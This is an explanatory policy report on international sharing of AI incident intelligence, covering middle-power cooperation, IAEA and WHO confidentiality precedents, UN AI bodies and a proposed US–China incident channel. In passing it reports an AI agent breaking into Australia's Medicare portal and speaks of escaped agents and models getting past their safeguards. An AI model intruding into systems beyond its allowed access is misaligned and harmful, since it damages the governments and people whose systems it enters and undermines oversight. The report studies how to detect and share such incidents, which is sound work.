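Its founding declaration is a political statement, not a binding treaty, and does not require members to tell each other about AI incidents, dangerous test results or planned export controls. The June order applied to every foreign national, so signing the declaration did not protect British or Japanese users from it.

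The coalition could still become useful for sharing intelligence, because its members have something to bargain with. South Korean companies make much of the advanced memory that AI chips need, and Japanese companies supply materials for making chips. In return for a warning, South Korea could offer Washington priority access to memory in a shortage, while a small state can offer goodwill. There is little sign so far that anyone has linked chip supplies to intelligence sharing, and a government might hesitate to do so, since threatening to withhold chips over a missing test report would damage both sides.

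### Cooperation among middle powers

The events of 2026 strengthened the argument that middle powers should rely more on each other. In AI, these are states with money and skilled researchers but no developer to match the leading ones in the United States and China. Virkkunen responded to the June order by saying that Europe has to build its own AI capabilities and depend less on single companies. Narayan has argued that Britain should develop more technology itself. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the United Nations that Britain wants to be an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles on advanced AI, and LBC reports that he plans to make this the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency.

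*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, which Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative published in 2025, goes further by proposing that middle powers pool their resources to develop advanced AI together. This would also give them more direct knowledge of its risks, because a government that owns part of a developer could read the logs of an accident itself instead of waiting for a foreign company to report it.

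The main objection is that middle powers have little first-hand evidence to share. If nine governments all depend on American companies for access, pooling their knowledge produces no new test results. They are also likely to lose access at the same time. One order from Washington in June affected London, Brussels and Tokyo on the same afternoon, so a government that lost one partner could not rely on a second.

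A joint developer could address this only after years of work and heavy spending. Its models would probably trail the best American ones, and it would know most about dangers that the leading developers had already encountered. The members would also have to agree on who controls the models and who profits from them, which could create the same rivalry over relative gains within the group.

However, middle powers already hold some evidence. Australia had records of the intrusion into its Medicare portal, though it did not examine them until OpenAI wrote to it. Nine members of the AI institutes' network have tested open-weight models together without the United States. If such models trail the leading ones by four to six months, as the British institute's reporting suggests, a group that tested nothing else would learn of a new hacking ability months after the US government did. That would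 be too late to influence the first release of a model with that ability, but it may be early enough to prepare for when criminals can download one.

The European Union's AI Office can also demand documents from American developers that sell in Europe. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have agreed to protect it. In principle, the Commission could therefore pass a developer's incident report to Canada or Japan without asking the US government. This would work better for incidents than for unreleased models, since most of the Office's powers concern models already on the market.

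Britain is in a more awkward position because its testing institute, the strongest among the middle powers, gets its most valuable results from unreleased American models and can't safely share those results without the developers' consent. Britain can more easily contribute its test methods, trained staff and findings on open-weight models.

A group of middle powers could start by agreeing to tell each other, within a day or two, whenever an AI agent breaks into a government system. Each member would control its own evidence, so none would need an American company's consent to share it. Members could also tell each other when a developer or a foreign government withdraws access to a model. In June, that would have shown them within hours which allies had lost access.

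## Sharing through bodies open to all states

An AI agent that breaks into government systems can reach any country with an internet connection, but most countries belong to none of the groups that exchange warnings. Warning every government directly is risky, because a secret shared with 192 governments will probably get out. A government can instead confide in a few staff at an international organisation, who check the intelligence and tell every member what they conclude, but not where the intelligence came from.

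### How an organisation can use a secret

The political scientists Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), explain when this works. They study a narrower situation than AI risk, in which one state knows that another has broken an international rule. If other states believe the accusation, they may help to stop or punish the violator, which Carnegie and Carson call the incrimination benefit. But publishing the evidence may let the violator, or anyone else under surveillance, change its behaviour in ways that harm the disclosing state, which is the adaptation cost. The disclosure dilemma arises only when a state faces both. For example, when Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, it alerted Serbian leaders, who could then destroy the graves and scatter the evidence.

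A state could instead remove the sensitive details and publish only its conclusion. In a draft of the book's theory chapter, Carnegie and Carson give two reasons why this often fails. Others may need the details to act. For example, peacekeepers can't investigate a ceasefire violation without knowing where it happened. The state also usually has a stake in the outcome, so others suspect it of manipulating them. Telling only the governments it trusts doesn't work either if it needs wider support. The United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a secret nuclear site, but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia to act on it.

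An organisation with what Carnegie and Carson call a confidentiality system can help in three steps.

1. It receives the intelligence and limits access to a few vetted staff. This may take a safe or a separate computer network, and penalties for leaking.
2. Its experts compare the intelligence with other sources. If the organisation has inspectors, it can treat the intelligence as a tip and send them to look.
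3. It tells all its members what it has concluded. If the inspectors found evidence of their own, it can publish that and never mention the tip.

Suppose a government intercepts messages showing that criminals are using an AI agent to exploit a flaw in the control software of water plants. If it published the messages, the criminals would change how they communicate. It could instead show the messages to three people at an international body, who would get a copy of the software, find the flaw themselves and warn every member to repair it. The criminals would learn that somebody had found the flaw, but not that anyone had read their messages.

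The organisation doesn't have to keep secrets perfectly. Suppose a state would gain 6 if other states believed its evidence and lose 10 if the target learned how the state got it. Publishing is worth −4, so the state stays silent. Telling an organisation that has a 20% chance of leaking is worth 6 − 2 = 4, and disclosure is worthwhile as long as that chance is below 60%. If other states only half believe the organisation's findings, the benefit falls to 3 and the limit to 30%, so a reputation for fairness matters as well as security. One official told Carnegie and Carson that his organisation's members expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems, but used the systems anyway because most outsiders couldn't get in.

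Carnegie and Carson give the example of the tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. American officials were reluctant to give it intelligence until it adopted procedures to protect confidential material. They then supplied evidence that helped it indict leaders including Slobodan Milošević. Carnegie and Carson estimate that almost half of international organisations have some process for handling confidential information. Some of these processes protect companies, which is relevant to AI because much of the evidence belongs to developers. For example, the secretariat of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, protects technical information with commercial value.

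### Nuclear inspectors and other people's intelligence

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* explains that before 1991, inspectors looked for undeclared production only at the sites a state had declared. The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme that year showed how much they could miss. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening of the Safeguards System* (1992), its Board reaffirmed in February 1992 that the agency could carry out special inspections and obtain additional information, though the Board expected special inspections to be rare.

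In the early 1990s the agency also began accepting intelligence from member states about other members. By 2012 its file on a state could combine the state's declarations with inspection data, commercial satellite images, trade data and intelligence (Carnegie Endowment, 2012).

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed AI treaty, cites an early case involving North Korea as a precedent. After member states gave the International Atomic Energy Agency intelligence, the agency demanded a special inspection over undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The shared intelligence had helped the agency make a formal, public demand, but the agency couldn't make North Korea comply.

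Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, tested their theory on the agency. They collected new data on intelligence that states had disclosed to it and analysed the full set of nuclear proliferation cases. They report that when the agency became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. They argue that the number fell because governments are less likely to build a secret facility if they think another state will report it.

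The finding on sharing is easier to believe than the finding on facilities. The agency gained the confidence to look for undeclared sites in the same years that it began to accept intelligence, and either change could have deterred violators. The cold war also ended. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, mostly for reasons unrelated to how well the agency kept secrets. Carnegie and Carson argue that the end of the cold war made the agency's reforms possible, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

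A count of suspected facilities also depends on what outsiders suspect. It could fall because states built fewer facilities or because they hid them better. But more intelligence should normally lead to more suspicion, so a fall in the count is some evidence for the theory.

The data on sharing have a similar weakness, because disclosures to the agency are secret. The documents that Carnegie and Carson deposited with their data come from the CIA, the IAEA, the US National Archives and two research archives in Washington. American disclosures are probably easier to find in such records than French or Russian ones.

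### Influence and distrust

An organisation that relies on its members' intelligence can act only on what they choose to send. Carnegie and Carson warn that this gives states with good intelligence a subtle form of power, because they can report a rival's violations and keep quiet about a friend's. In 1978 the United States withheld clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret weapons programme. *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of Carnegie and Carson's book, reports that the United States has shared more intelligence with the IAEA than any other state, and that the agency has scrutinised Iran more closely than Pakistan as a result.

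That comparison probably overstates American influence. Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the agency has much less authority to inspect there than in Iran, regardless of what Washington tells it. But the general problem is real, and it would be worse for AI. A few governments have tested nearly all the advanced models that anyone outside the AI companies has tested. If they gave an international body plenty of intelligence on foreign models and none on their own companies' models, its warnings could be accurate but still badly misleading about where the danger lies.

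In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) argues that intelligence agencies and international inspectors need each other. Agencies are better at finding the first signs of cheating, while inspectors can go to a site because states regard them as legitimate. He concludes that sharing is critical to verifying arms control agreements, despite the risks to both. The agency that shares may lose a source, and the inspectors' organisation may lose its legitimacy if the intelligence proves false or if members come to see its inspectors as spies for someone else.

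Iran's case shows both risks. In 2011 the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, suggested that Iran had worked on nuclear weapons, relying partly on intelligence from member states. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs, 2012) recounts that Russia protested, and that its diplomats had for several years criticised the agency's methods as "intelligence-driven". Iran claimed to speak for more than a hundred non-aligned countries when it accused the West of using the agency to spy on weaker states. In late 2012 someone leaked an Iranian document with nuclear calculations to the Associated Press, which attributed the leak to officials of a country critical of Iran's programme. Hibbs thought the agency had probably already seen the document and debated whether it was genuine.

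Hibbs also points out that a state usually degrades its evidence before giving it to the agency, for example by blurring a photograph, which makes the evidence harder to authenticate. Removing details can therefore be a problem even when states share with a body they trust with secrets, because that body may not get the originals.

Critics have asked for better procedures. An article in Russia in Global Affairs claims that almost all the Board's findings that a state had broken its obligations were based on information from third parties, although members had never agreed on a trusted process for handling it. LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* relays a complaint that the agency has no established way to show such information to the accused state. The article recommends borrowing from the bodies for chemical weapons and nuclear tests, where a member can make an allegation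 openly. That would be fairer to the accused state, but that state might then work out who had been watching it, and the sender would face the same dilemma as before.

The agency has sometimes rejected intelligence from powerful members. In 2003 Amano's predecessor, Mohamed ElBaradei, concluded that intelligence about a revived Iraqi nuclear programme was not genuine. He was right, and although his conclusion did not prevent the war, it probably improved the agency's reputation more than any confidentiality rule could have.

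### The health regulations as a second model

The IAEA looks for cheating, whereas the World Health Organization (WHO) has a system in which states warn each other about events that may not be anybody's fault. The WHO system is closer to what most people have in mind for AI.

Under the International Health Regulations, which members revised in 2005, a government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may become an international emergency. Four questions help it decide:

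- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

Two "yes" answers are enough to require a report. A few diseases, including smallpox, always require one. The WHO can also act on unofficial reports, such as news stories. It must ask the government concerned to verify them, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply. Members added much of this after China concealed the spread of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, for months in 2002 and 2003.

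The system faced its hardest test when COVID-19 emerged. On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China noticed a statement about cases of viral pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health commission. The WHO asked the Chinese government for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, later than the rules allow. That day, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had privately warned colleagues. The Associated Press later reported that government laboratories had decoded the virus's genome more than a week before a Chinese team published it on 11 January. The WHO declared an emergency on 30 January, but an independent panel that reviewed the response concluded that the outbreak probably met the criteria by 22 January.

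The WHO's power to use unofficial reports worked, since the WHO did not have to wait for Beijing to contact it. The duty to share details worked much less well, because the WHO could ask for details but couldn't inspect a laboratory or impose a penalty.

Governments have reason to fear reporting. In November 2021 South African scientists identified the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and their government told the WHO on 24 November. Within two days Britain had stopped flights from southern Africa, and the European Union and the United States had announced restrictions. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the country was suffering for being good at detecting variants. Dutch officials later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before the first flight bans. The regulations require governments to justify such restrictions to the WHO, but there is no penalty for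 failing to do so.

Suppose a state loses 10 in trade and travel if it reports an outbreak early, and 30 if it is caught hiding one. It expects to lose less by hiding the outbreak if the chance of getting caught is below one third. For many diseases the chance is well above one third, because sick travellers and local doctors make outbreaks hard to conceal. An AI incident inside a developer's own network may have only a 5% chance of becoming known. The penalty for hiding it would then have to exceed 200 to make reporting worthwhile.

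The four questions would work fairly well for AI. Officials applying a version of them to the Medicare breach would have called its impact minor. But it was the first known case of its kind, and other agents could plausibly have got into other countries' portals, so two answers would have been "yes". That would have been enough to require a report, although the breach fell below the thresholds in the American state laws.

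Other parts of the health system don't suit AI well. The state where an outbreak occurs has the duty to report it, and can do so because its own doctors see the patients. In the Medicare case, the evidence was in an American company's logs, so the Australian government had nothing to report until September. A treaty on AI would need to give the duty to report to the developer's home government as well as the victim's.

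States also compete more over AI than over disease, because many want a powerful AI model and few want a dangerous virus. A report on how a model got past its safeguards could help someone build a better model. Sharing a genome sequence carries some of the same risk, since it helps people make vaccines but could in principle help someone make a weapon. However, health researchers usually need the sequence at once, and the benefit of sharing it is enormous. For most AI incidents, a network operator can act on a warning that omits the method.

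### The AI bodies that exist

At the end of 2026, three international bodies or projects give governments a common source of information about AI, but none is set up to handle secrets.

| | Task | Who takes part | Evidence | Known way to receive secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity | Existing research | None |
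| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Discuss how to govern AI | All UN members, along with companies, researchers and civil society | The panel's report, written submissions and speeches | None |
| International AI Safety Report | Review the science on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI | More than 100 experts, with advisers from about 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | Published research and company documents | None |

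The General Assembly set up the first two together. People Matters' *'Every country has a seat at the table'* traces the Dialogue to Resolution 79/325, which limits both bodies to non-military AI. Intelligence on a foreign army's use of AI would therefore be outside their scope, even if they could protect it.

The scientific panel chose independence over access to government information. According to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*, its members came from more than 2,600 candidates and answer to no government, company or institution, including the UN. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, co-chair the panel. The United States, which has the most information to share, voted against the members' appointment in February 2026, so the panel can't count on its help.

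The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, covering subjects from AI science to child safety. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes its main concern, that by the time evidence about a danger is clear "it may be too late to act on it". The panel's reliance on published research makes this problem worse. Its experts took three months to write the report, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). SecureBio had 22 days to test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, so four models could be tested for that long and released, one after another, in the time it takes to write one report.

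The panel has since published its first thematic report, on AI agents. In it, the panel urges governments to introduce safeguards without waiting for scientists to explain exactly how accidents happen, according to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI, il panel ONU chiede regole subito ai governi*. The advice is sensible but too general to tell a government which system to switch off immediately.

Giving the panel secret information could also damage it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that such a body must balance scientific independence against political legitimacy, and loses authority if it fails. Scientists on the panel who cited evidence they couldn't show would be asking readers for the kind of trust that the IAEA took decades to earn and that some of its members still withhold.

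The Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Every government had an equal seat, and El Salvador and Estonia shared the chair. Participants called for an inclusive system of AI governance, but the meeting created no duty to report anything. A meeting with 193 delegations and invited companies is also very poorly suited to sharing secrets. However, governments could use it to negotiate the terms on which another body would receive them.

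The International AI Safety Report is older than the UN bodies. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, and full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. Bengio chairs it as well. The British AI institute provides its secretariat, so people who know unpublished test results work close to the report's writers. But the report has to cite evidence that readers can check, so a secret result can influence it only after publication. Anyone can read the report, but only the governments that joined the project nominate advisers, so it is not quite a multilateral body in the sense used here.

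All three bodies do well on most of the five conditions for sharing when the material is public evidence. They hold little that others could misuse, so a leak would do no harm and nobody needs to control the recipients. They give the same material to rivals and friends, which keeps the effect on relative power small, and they ask for nothing in return. They do worse with secret intelligence, because none of them has any of its own and none offers a sender much protection or a reliable return. The Dialogue could help with the return, because a government could use it to offer money or training in exchange for incident reports.

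### States that nobody warns

The network of AI institutes includes eight countries outside the European Union, and the EU's seat covers 27 more. The other 158 UN members have no seat. Many of them use the same American and Chinese models as everyone else, run older software, and have few people who could investigate an intrusion. Secretary-General António Guterres told a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026 that many countries lack the expertise to assess AI systems or protect their citizens, according to TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*.

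These states have reason to fear that warnings will go only to a small group of governments. If thirty-five governments quietly repair a flaw in a widely used payment system, criminals who know about the flaw can turn to countries that haven't been warned. The group gains some protection, but the other countries may be worse off than if nobody had been told. Their losses can also spread to the group through banks, suppliers and shared networks.

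An excluded state has little reason to report its own incidents to governments that never warn it. The first signs of a new kind of fraud may appear in a country with weak defences and a language that developers rarely test. If that country's police have no one abroad to report to, the leading states will learn of the fraud later than they could have.

Excluded governments, however, ask for help building capacity more than for warnings. Organisations and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A ministry needs some capacity to use a warning, because it must be able to tell whether it runs the affected software. Guterres said in Barbados that a UN-supported network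 for training and research had 27 centres across five regions, and he has proposed a fund to support such work, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Centres like these could receive technical warnings for governments that have no AI institute and help them act.

### What a universal body would need

The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that Guterres wants governments to agree on a multilateral framework for AI risks by 2027, with independent oversight. WAM adds that he wants the framework to include sharing lessons from serious incidents. Governments could share those lessons through accounts of old cases with sensitive details removed, but getting them to hand over current intelligence would be much harder.

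A small office would be safer than a large one. Carnegie and Carson find that organisations with narrow functions protect information better than the sprawling UN bureaucracy. The draft of their book cites an estimate that most diplomats in New York assume the United States intercepts their communications. The office might have twenty vetted staff, its own computers and a location outside UN headquarters. National governments would have to agree to prosecute anyone who leaked, because an international body can't imprison its own staff.

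There is some evidence that such protection can last. States have long feared that IAEA inspectors might steal industrial secrets, and Japan pressed for especially strict rules against disclosure. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) quotes an agency report that there had been no substantiated leak of inspection data since 1970. This is the agency's own claim, and because it covers only inspection data, it is weak evidence of how well the agency protects intelligence from spies. An AI office would also be a more tempting target, since a thief could use a stolen hacking method within hours.

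The office would need a way to check what it received. Carnegie and Carson argue that even an organisation with no inspectors can do this by comparing submissions from different states. For AI, the office could also run its own tests on open-weight models and common software. Testing closed models would be harder because developers would have to give it access. Companies have objected to such scrutiny before. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) attributes the rejection of a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention partly to concerns about proprietary information. The office would meet less resistance if it never asked for a model's weights or training methods, but it could then verify less.

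Reporting rules could follow the health regulations, with a short list of questions, a deadline, and permission for the office to use reports from victims, researchers and companies. Those reports would also limit the influence of the states with the most intelligence, since the office would not depend entirely on what they chose to send. The office would have to let a country or company reply before naming it. It could leave the name out of urgent warnings, because a hospital in Peru needs to know which software to repair and can wait to find out whose agent attacked it.

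States would want to know who could see their submissions. Under the proposed superintelligence treaty, the technical body would, unusually, pass everything it receives or generates to the United States and China to support their own verification efforts. That might be necessary to win the two powers' support. But any state that shared information with the body would also be sharing it with both of them, which is very different from what the IAEA promises.

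Finally, a body open to all states needs funding. When states negotiated nuclear inspections, developing countries worried about the cost, and Hibbs noted that the IAEA's members had refused to give it enough money to keep up with growing nuclear activity. A body that tests AI models needs expensive computers and staff whom AI developers would also like to hire. If a few rich states paid for most of this, other states might suspect them of deciding which warnings the body issued.

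### Small groups or a universal body

There is a strong case for leaving sensitive exchange to small groups. They already have secure networks and staff who know each other, and they can exclude a government that employs criminal hackers. A universal body can't easily exclude anyone, because its value comes from being open to all states. It would add another place where secrets could leak and another step before a warning went out. Small groups can also publish warnings themselves, as the Five Eyes did in June 2026, so it isn't obvious that anyone needs a new organisation to do this.

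Indonesia or Brazil may reasonably wonder whether a warning from the Five Eyes is a sales pitch, since one of the five allies has authority over most of the leading developers. An independent office could answer that question by repeating the test, without revealing how the allies found the danger. It would also give the other 158 governments somewhere to send their own reports.

Small groups and the universal office can divide the work according to what recipients need. Elicitation techniques, results from unreleased models and intercepts of named hackers are useful to a few capable partners but dangerous if shared widely, so they should stay within small groups. Almost any government can use a notice that a product has a flaw or that agents are attacking a certain kind of portal, and the benefit grows as more governments act on it. The universal office should start with these notices. It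 would see a secret source only when a sender chose to reveal one to make its notice credible.

The weakness of this division is that the small groups would decide when everyone else hears, and they could always find a reason to wait another week. A fixed limit would help. Once a group had warned its own members about a flaw in widely used software, it would have to send the office a version of the warning that leaves out the method within, say, five days. If the developer had no repair ready by then, the office could still use the notice to tell governments to take the software offline. The group's members might resent the deadline, but they would already have had five days to protect themselves.

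## Sharing between rivals: the United States and China

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable AI models, so a body open to all states would need both countries as members to understand the risks fully. But many small groups exist partly to keep one of the two out. The Five Eyes spy on China, and the network of AI institutes has no Chinese member. In 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to discuss AI risks directly and set up an incident channel.

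A bilateral deal is easier for both the United States and China to accept than a new international body. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports in *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025) that Ma called for equal participation and equal decision-making in AI governance. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A bilateral channel gives China equal standing with the United States without putting the United States under an outside authority.

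Equal standing also rules out the kind of hierarchy Walsh describes, in which a dominant state inspects its partner's intelligence work. In September the two leaders endorsed a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said reciprocity means neither side stands above the other, according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a supplement in the Los Angeles Times by the state newspaper China Daily. The two countries must therefore rely on checking, mutual benefit and whatever trust they can build.

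### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists (quoted in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026)). The Chinese statement did not mention a protocol.

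The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in May 2024, but it produced no major agreement, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

On the weekend of 19 and 20 September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, Bessent pressed Chinese officials for an incident channel, according to the American account in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), describes the AI talks as part of wider consultations on trade and calls them candid, in-depth and constructive.

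After the visit, each government published a list of results. Both lists include a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The American list is The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese list is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

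The two lists differ in two details. The American list has the next exchange happening "by" November and the Chinese list "in" November, so a meeting in October would have satisfied only the first. The American list uses "super intelligence" throughout and reports that the leaders agreed on the term, while the Chinese list uses "AI". This difference is harmless if "super intelligence" is only a new name for AI, but an official who wanted to avoid sending an alert could argue that an accident with an ordinary model did not involve super intelligence.

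Bessent gave the fullest official description of the plan in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November. He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), which the Azerbaijani agency Report based on the official text, adds that the channel would let each country promptly notify the other of serious incidents with its own models. Bessent described both the dialogue and the channel as work in progress.

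Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, Xi said that the countries should guard together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The next day Bessent went further, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA did not find this agreement in any written statement from the talks. In November 2024, by contrast, both governments said in writing that Xi and President Biden wanted to keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under human control. Trump also spoke after Shenzhen of creating some shared safety mechanisms, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli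 się w sprawie AI*.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. A single Taiwanese report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, said both sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the exchange as due that month, so it evidently did not count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange. Neither government appears to have announced the meeting since. The two sides may have met quietly, postponed the meeting or decided that the Shenzhen conversation was enough.

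The silence is noticeable because the same governments announce other meetings quickly. Their working group on agriculture met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's Commerce Ministry announced the meeting the next day (Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026)). Farm trade is an easier subject, though, and the ministry has more reason to publicize those talks because it promotes soybean deals to the public. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

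### What would set off an alert

The public statements say that a channel will exist but give very little detail about how it would work. VOA asked several American experts what should set off an alert. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggested that one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

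Triolo's trigger is broader than Chan's. If an American agent had broken into a Chinese health portal as OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, Triolo's trigger would have required an alert. Chan's probably would not have, since Australian ministers called the impact minor. A broad trigger could bring many trivial alerts, but a narrow one might leave the channel unused for years, so nobody would know whether the channel worked.

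Bessent's phrase about a country's own models is also ambiguous. Chinese developers release many open-weight models. If a criminal in Texas used one to attack a bank in Shanghai, the model would be Chinese but the evidence would be in the United States. The American government would be better placed to send the alert but could say the model wasn't its responsibility.

Intelligence on deliberate attacks is harder still to share. Melanie Sisson of Brookings separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government might report an accident but would be unlikely to report its own attack. The channel could still help when the victim can't tell whether it is facing an accident or an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche as saying it is unclear how either government would assure the other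 that AI agents inside the other's infrastructure were not part of a deliberate attack.

Suppose China finds an American AI agent in its power grid and, before hearing anything from Washington, thinks there is a 20% chance that the intrusion is deliberate. Suppose also that Washington would falsely report a deliberate intrusion as an accident 10% of the time. How China should interpret a notice from Washington, or the lack of one, depends on how often Washington learns of real accidents in time to report them.

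| Share of accidents that Washington reports in time | Chance of an attack if Washington sends a notice | Chance of an attack if Washington is silent |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 69% |
| 30% | 8% | 24% |

A notice is reassuring in both cases. But when Washington normally reports its accidents, silence makes China think an attack is much more likely, even if a company simply hasn't noticed that its agent is missing. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the Medicare breach. A channel that carried only notices could therefore make an unreported accident more dangerous than having no channel. The recipient also needs to be able to ask a question, and to accept "we don't know yet" as an honest answer for a day or two.

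### Who sends it, and what the recipient may do

No public statement covers who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). UDN reports that Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, chaired the September talks. Both men have authority and know each other from trade negotiations, but neither runs an agency that tests AI models or defends computer networks. Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions.

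Each possible office has drawbacks. The American AI centre, CAISI, understands models but is small and has no permanent head. The White House task force on AI has more influence, but its leader is also the director of national intelligence, and a Chinese official may hesitate to report a security failure to him. China's cyberspace authorities would be a natural choice because they already receive reports of serious network incidents, but they also have other interests.

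Berkowitz notes that the governments have not said what a notice would contain or how a recipient could check it. A recipient can search its own networks for signs of the intrusion, but it can't inspect the foreign developer's logs. The sender could offer some evidence by giving the exact time it will shut the agent down. If the activity stops at that time, the recipient knows that the sender controls the agent, though a government calling off its own attack could provide the same evidence.

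The two governments may find it hardest to agree on how a notice can be used, because the third-party rule doesn't limit what the recipient itself does with the information. An American notice about a flaw in port software could reach Chinese hackers, and the United States could use a Chinese notice as evidence in a prosecution or as a reason for new sanctions. Each government would probably send less if it expected the other to use its notices in these ways.

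The United States and China could agree that recipients may use notices only to protect networks and find victims, and that they may tell the owner of an affected system without asking first. Nobody could fully enforce the limit on use. Triolo expects an incident channel to stay useful in tense periods only if both countries protect the sensitive information sent through it.

### Hotlines and August 2022

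Hotlines are one kind of confidence-building measure, a step that makes governments less likely to misread each other without requiring them to give up weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Operators exchanged test messages every hour, so both sides knew the line worked.

A 1971 agreement between the same two countries is a closer model for AI. It required each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Each also had to notify the other if its warning systems detected unidentified objects and the detection could create such a risk. The agreement covered both a country's own accidents and alarming events it could not explain, while Bessent's description of the AI channel covers only a country's own accidents.

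The American and Chinese armed forces have had their own communication lines for years, but the record is discouraging. Beijing suspended the hotline in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said Beijing refused its request for a call between the defence chiefs. The countries agreed to reopen the hotline in November 2023 but have used it little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, citing the South China Morning Post.

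Beijing closed the line as a punishment when the risk of a misunderstanding was unusually high, and it could do the same to an AI channel. The suspension lasted about 15 months. If a leading model gained a new hacking ability at the start of a suspension that long, and open-weight models trailed by six months, criminals could use the ability for nine months before the two governments spoke again.

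An AI channel could be harder to give up than the military line. China may have seen the military line as something the Americans wanted more, while a warning about an escaped agent protects the country that receives it. But trade officials run the AI dialogue, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the truce collapsed, the AI talks could stop too. A separate written agreement that technical staff will keep the channel open when other talks stop would give the channel some protection.

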